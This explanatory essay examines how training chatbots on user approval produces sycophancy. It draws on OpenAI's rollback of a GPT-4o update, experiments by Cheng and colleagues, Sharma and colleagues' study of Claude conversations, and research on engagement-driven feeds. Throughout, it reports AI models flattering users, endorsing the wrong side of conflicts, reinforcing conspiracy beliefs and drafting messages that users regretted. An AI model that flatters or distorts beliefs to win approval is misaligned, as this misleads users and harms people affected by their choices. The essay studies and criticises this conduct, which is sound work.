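Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that praises their business plan to one that lists its faults. A preference model trained on their choices will give praise the higher score. If training continued until the chatbot always gave the highest-scoring answer, it would praise every plan, including those of the 40% who wanted to hear the faults. Companies don't usually optimize a single score that far, but the training moves the chatbot in that direction.

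User approval reinforces the model's answers, and the answers may also reinforce the user's behavior. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, and it praises him. His thumbs-up trains the chatbot to give more praise. If the praise makes him more likely to consult the chatbot about the next quarrel, it reinforces his asking and is therefore good for him by Skinner's definition of the good. But this cycle can continue whether or not the advice helps him and his sister make up.

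### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too much, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. The updated model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

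Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's usual tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

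The A/B test unsurprisingly didn't reveal the problem, because OpenAI was judging the model by much the same standard, user approval, that had helped to cause it. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that flatters more will do better in any test that measures approval.

The update reached all its intended users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

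OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the ratings look good. It also said it would take its testers' impressions more seriously and let some volunteers try new versions early. Its explanation of what went wrong is plausible, but its accounts include no results for a model trained without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

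### Experiments on flattery

Experiments provide better evidence that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged that the writer was in the wrong. Each participant then saw an answer that either took the writer's side or agreed with the readers. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

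Participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows the average difference that flattery made on these seven-point scales, compared with disapproval:

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, answer in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, answer supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
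| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The style of the answer and its supposed author made no significant difference to these judgements. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had seen flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

People nevertheless rated the flattering answers about 9–15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They called it objective or fair about as often as other participants said this of the disapproving chatbot.

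These are large effects for a single conversation, but they compare flattery with disapproval rather than with balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chats in a preprint with the same title. One version of GPT-4o treated the user's actions as justified and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whoever was to blame. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot gave them bad advice. So the live chats show that a chatbot can change people's judgement, but not how often flattery made it worse. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of that, if Reddit's readers judged correctly who was at fault.

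It is also unclear who is worse off when someone doesn't apologise. The man who quarrelled with his sister may miss her, or he may be happier without her while she suffers. Flattering him is bad for him only in the first case, though it may be wrong in both.

Ordinary chatbots flatter people without being told to. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up. The researchers tested the models in 2025, so newer ones may flatter people more or less than these did.

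### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated. They used Claude to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. For example, Claude might agree with a woman that the government is spying on her, call her partner a narcissist, or write all her messages to him. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

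The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average to conversations with signs that they had acted against their values, but more than average to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Some of these users had adopted conspiracy theories and ended relationships because of them, and most still believed the theories.

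People may withdraw their approval once they notice a mistake, but they can't if they never notice it. The evidence about regret is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used complaints to select the conversations, and people who have just complained tend to give bad ratings. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed regret that came a week later.

Such cases seem to be rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, 0.048% contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it.

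Training doesn't automatically reinforce these conversations just because users like them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, such as a confident verdict on someone else's moral dilemma. They had Claude write 32 answers to each and checked which the preference model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. The preference model therefore didn't favour them as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably penalise them either.

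### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies rely more on what people do than on ratings. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each person, they collected the ten tweets that the platform's algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

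Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the results for the recent tweets varied. The tweets Twitter ranked highest expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. These differences are small to moderate. Because the recent tweets came from accounts people had chosen to follow, those choices alone don't explain the extra anger.

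Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. But the participants didn't prefer the political tweets it selected. If we measure value by engagement, Twitter was giving these people what they wanted, but their stated preferences make that less certain. Their answers may also be unreliable. Someone might tell a researcher that she wants less political abuse because that is the respectable answer, but still seek it out.

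### Why more engagement can mean less satisfaction

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) say that a company that cares only about its users' welfare could make the same mistake. They imagine a host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest couldn't stop eating them and was hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been kind.

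Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. Suppose she is watching short videos. The reflective part decides whether to open the site. After each video, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive part starts another automatically; otherwise the reflective part decides whether to continue. There is also a probability *q* after each video that she would still benefit from the next. Each video is worth *v* to her on average until she has had enough, and nothing after that. Each also takes time that she could have spent on something worth *W*.

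She watches an average of 1/(1 − *q*) videos before she has had enough, and then *p*/(1 − *p*) more before she manages to stop. Her net benefit from a visit is therefore

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, changes to the site could have these effects:

| Site | *p* | *q* | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
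| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Very hard to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | −4 |

A company can lengthen a user's visits by making its videos interesting for longer or by making them harder to stop watching, but only the first makes her better off. If the videos become very hard to stop watching, she loses more from a visit than she gains, so she stops opening the site. A company that kept making its videos more tempting would see visits get longer until people suddenly deleted their accounts.

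Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that what a user actually wants is only what the reflective part of her prefers, and no record of her visits could confirm this. Their model also fits autoplaying videos better than it fits ratings. Cheng's participants had time to think about the answers they received and still rated the flattering ones higher.

### Remedies

Companies could ask people again once they have seen how things turned out. OpenAI said it would give a lot of weight to long-term satisfaction, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots could check in with users from time to time. This would probably help when someone regrets sending a message. It would help less with a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy, because a month later he may be even more grateful to the chatbot. To discount his approval, the company has to decide that his belief is false, which is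 easy in this case. The company would also have to decide when to ask, because a woman who left her partner on a chatbot's advice may be miserable after a week and glad after a year.

Some researchers would instead look at whether people come back. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that uses return visits as a sign of deeper preferences. This makes sense in Kleinberg's model, where the reflective part of a person decides whether to open the site. But people said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot, so rewarding a chatbot for return visits might lead to more flattery.

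Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets by how much people said they wanted to see them. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile material, but may have given people more tweets that agreed with their own views. The evidence is limited because the researchers reordered tweets they had already collected, and nobody used the new ranking day to day. Someone would also have to decide whether people should see opinions they disagree with when they say they would rather not. Asking people what they want isn't a complete solution for chatbots, since a thumbs-up is already a kind of stated preference.

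Another approach is to write down how a model should behave and train it to follow those principles. OpenAI's principles, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but it wasn't testing whether the model complied. Anthropic's preference model for helpful, honest and harmless answers had mixed results. Written principles have the advantage that people can read them and object. But somebody has to write and interpret them, and a rule in favour of honesty doesn't settle how bluntly a chatbot should tell a grieving man that he was partly to blame for an accident. OpenAI has said it is exploring ways to let the public influence its models' default behaviour. That would involve more people in the decision, but most of them might like flattery too.

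Some researchers want AI systems to use richer models of people's values. Sharma and colleagues cite an argument by Joe Edelman and others that rankings and unstructured text don't represent values well enough. They distinguish values, which guide a person in many situations, from a preference she has on one occasion. A chatbot that remembered how much a woman cares about fairness could ask whether the angry message she wants to send to her brother is fair. This might be better than learning from her thumbs-up, because the standard would be her own. But Sharma and colleagues propose such personalised models as a subject for research and report no results. The designer would also have to decide whether to infer her values from her earlier statements about fairness or from what she now says about her brother.

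### The case for deferring to users

Each of these remedies disregards some of what users approve of, so someone has to decide which approval to disregard. Theories of informed desire have the same difficulty in deciding which desires are mistaken. There is still a good case for deferring to users most of the time. A company knows very little about a user's life, and it may profit from its own view of what is good for her. Sharma and colleagues, who also worry about harmful conversations, warn that a chatbot that replaces a person's values with its own can disempower her, even if the aim is to help. Users' feedback also helped OpenAI notice within days that its update was bad.

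People want different things from a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality can't suit everyone and promised to let users choose between several. A man might ask for blunt criticism of his business plans, and the chatbot could keep giving it even on days when he would enjoy praise. A widower who knows that his chatbot flatters everybody may still like to hear that his soup sounds delicious, and it is hard to see why OpenAI should prevent that.

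Deferring to a user is harder to justify when doing so harms someone else. If a chatbot tells a man that he owes his sister no apology, he can give the answer a thumbs-up, but she can't rate it.
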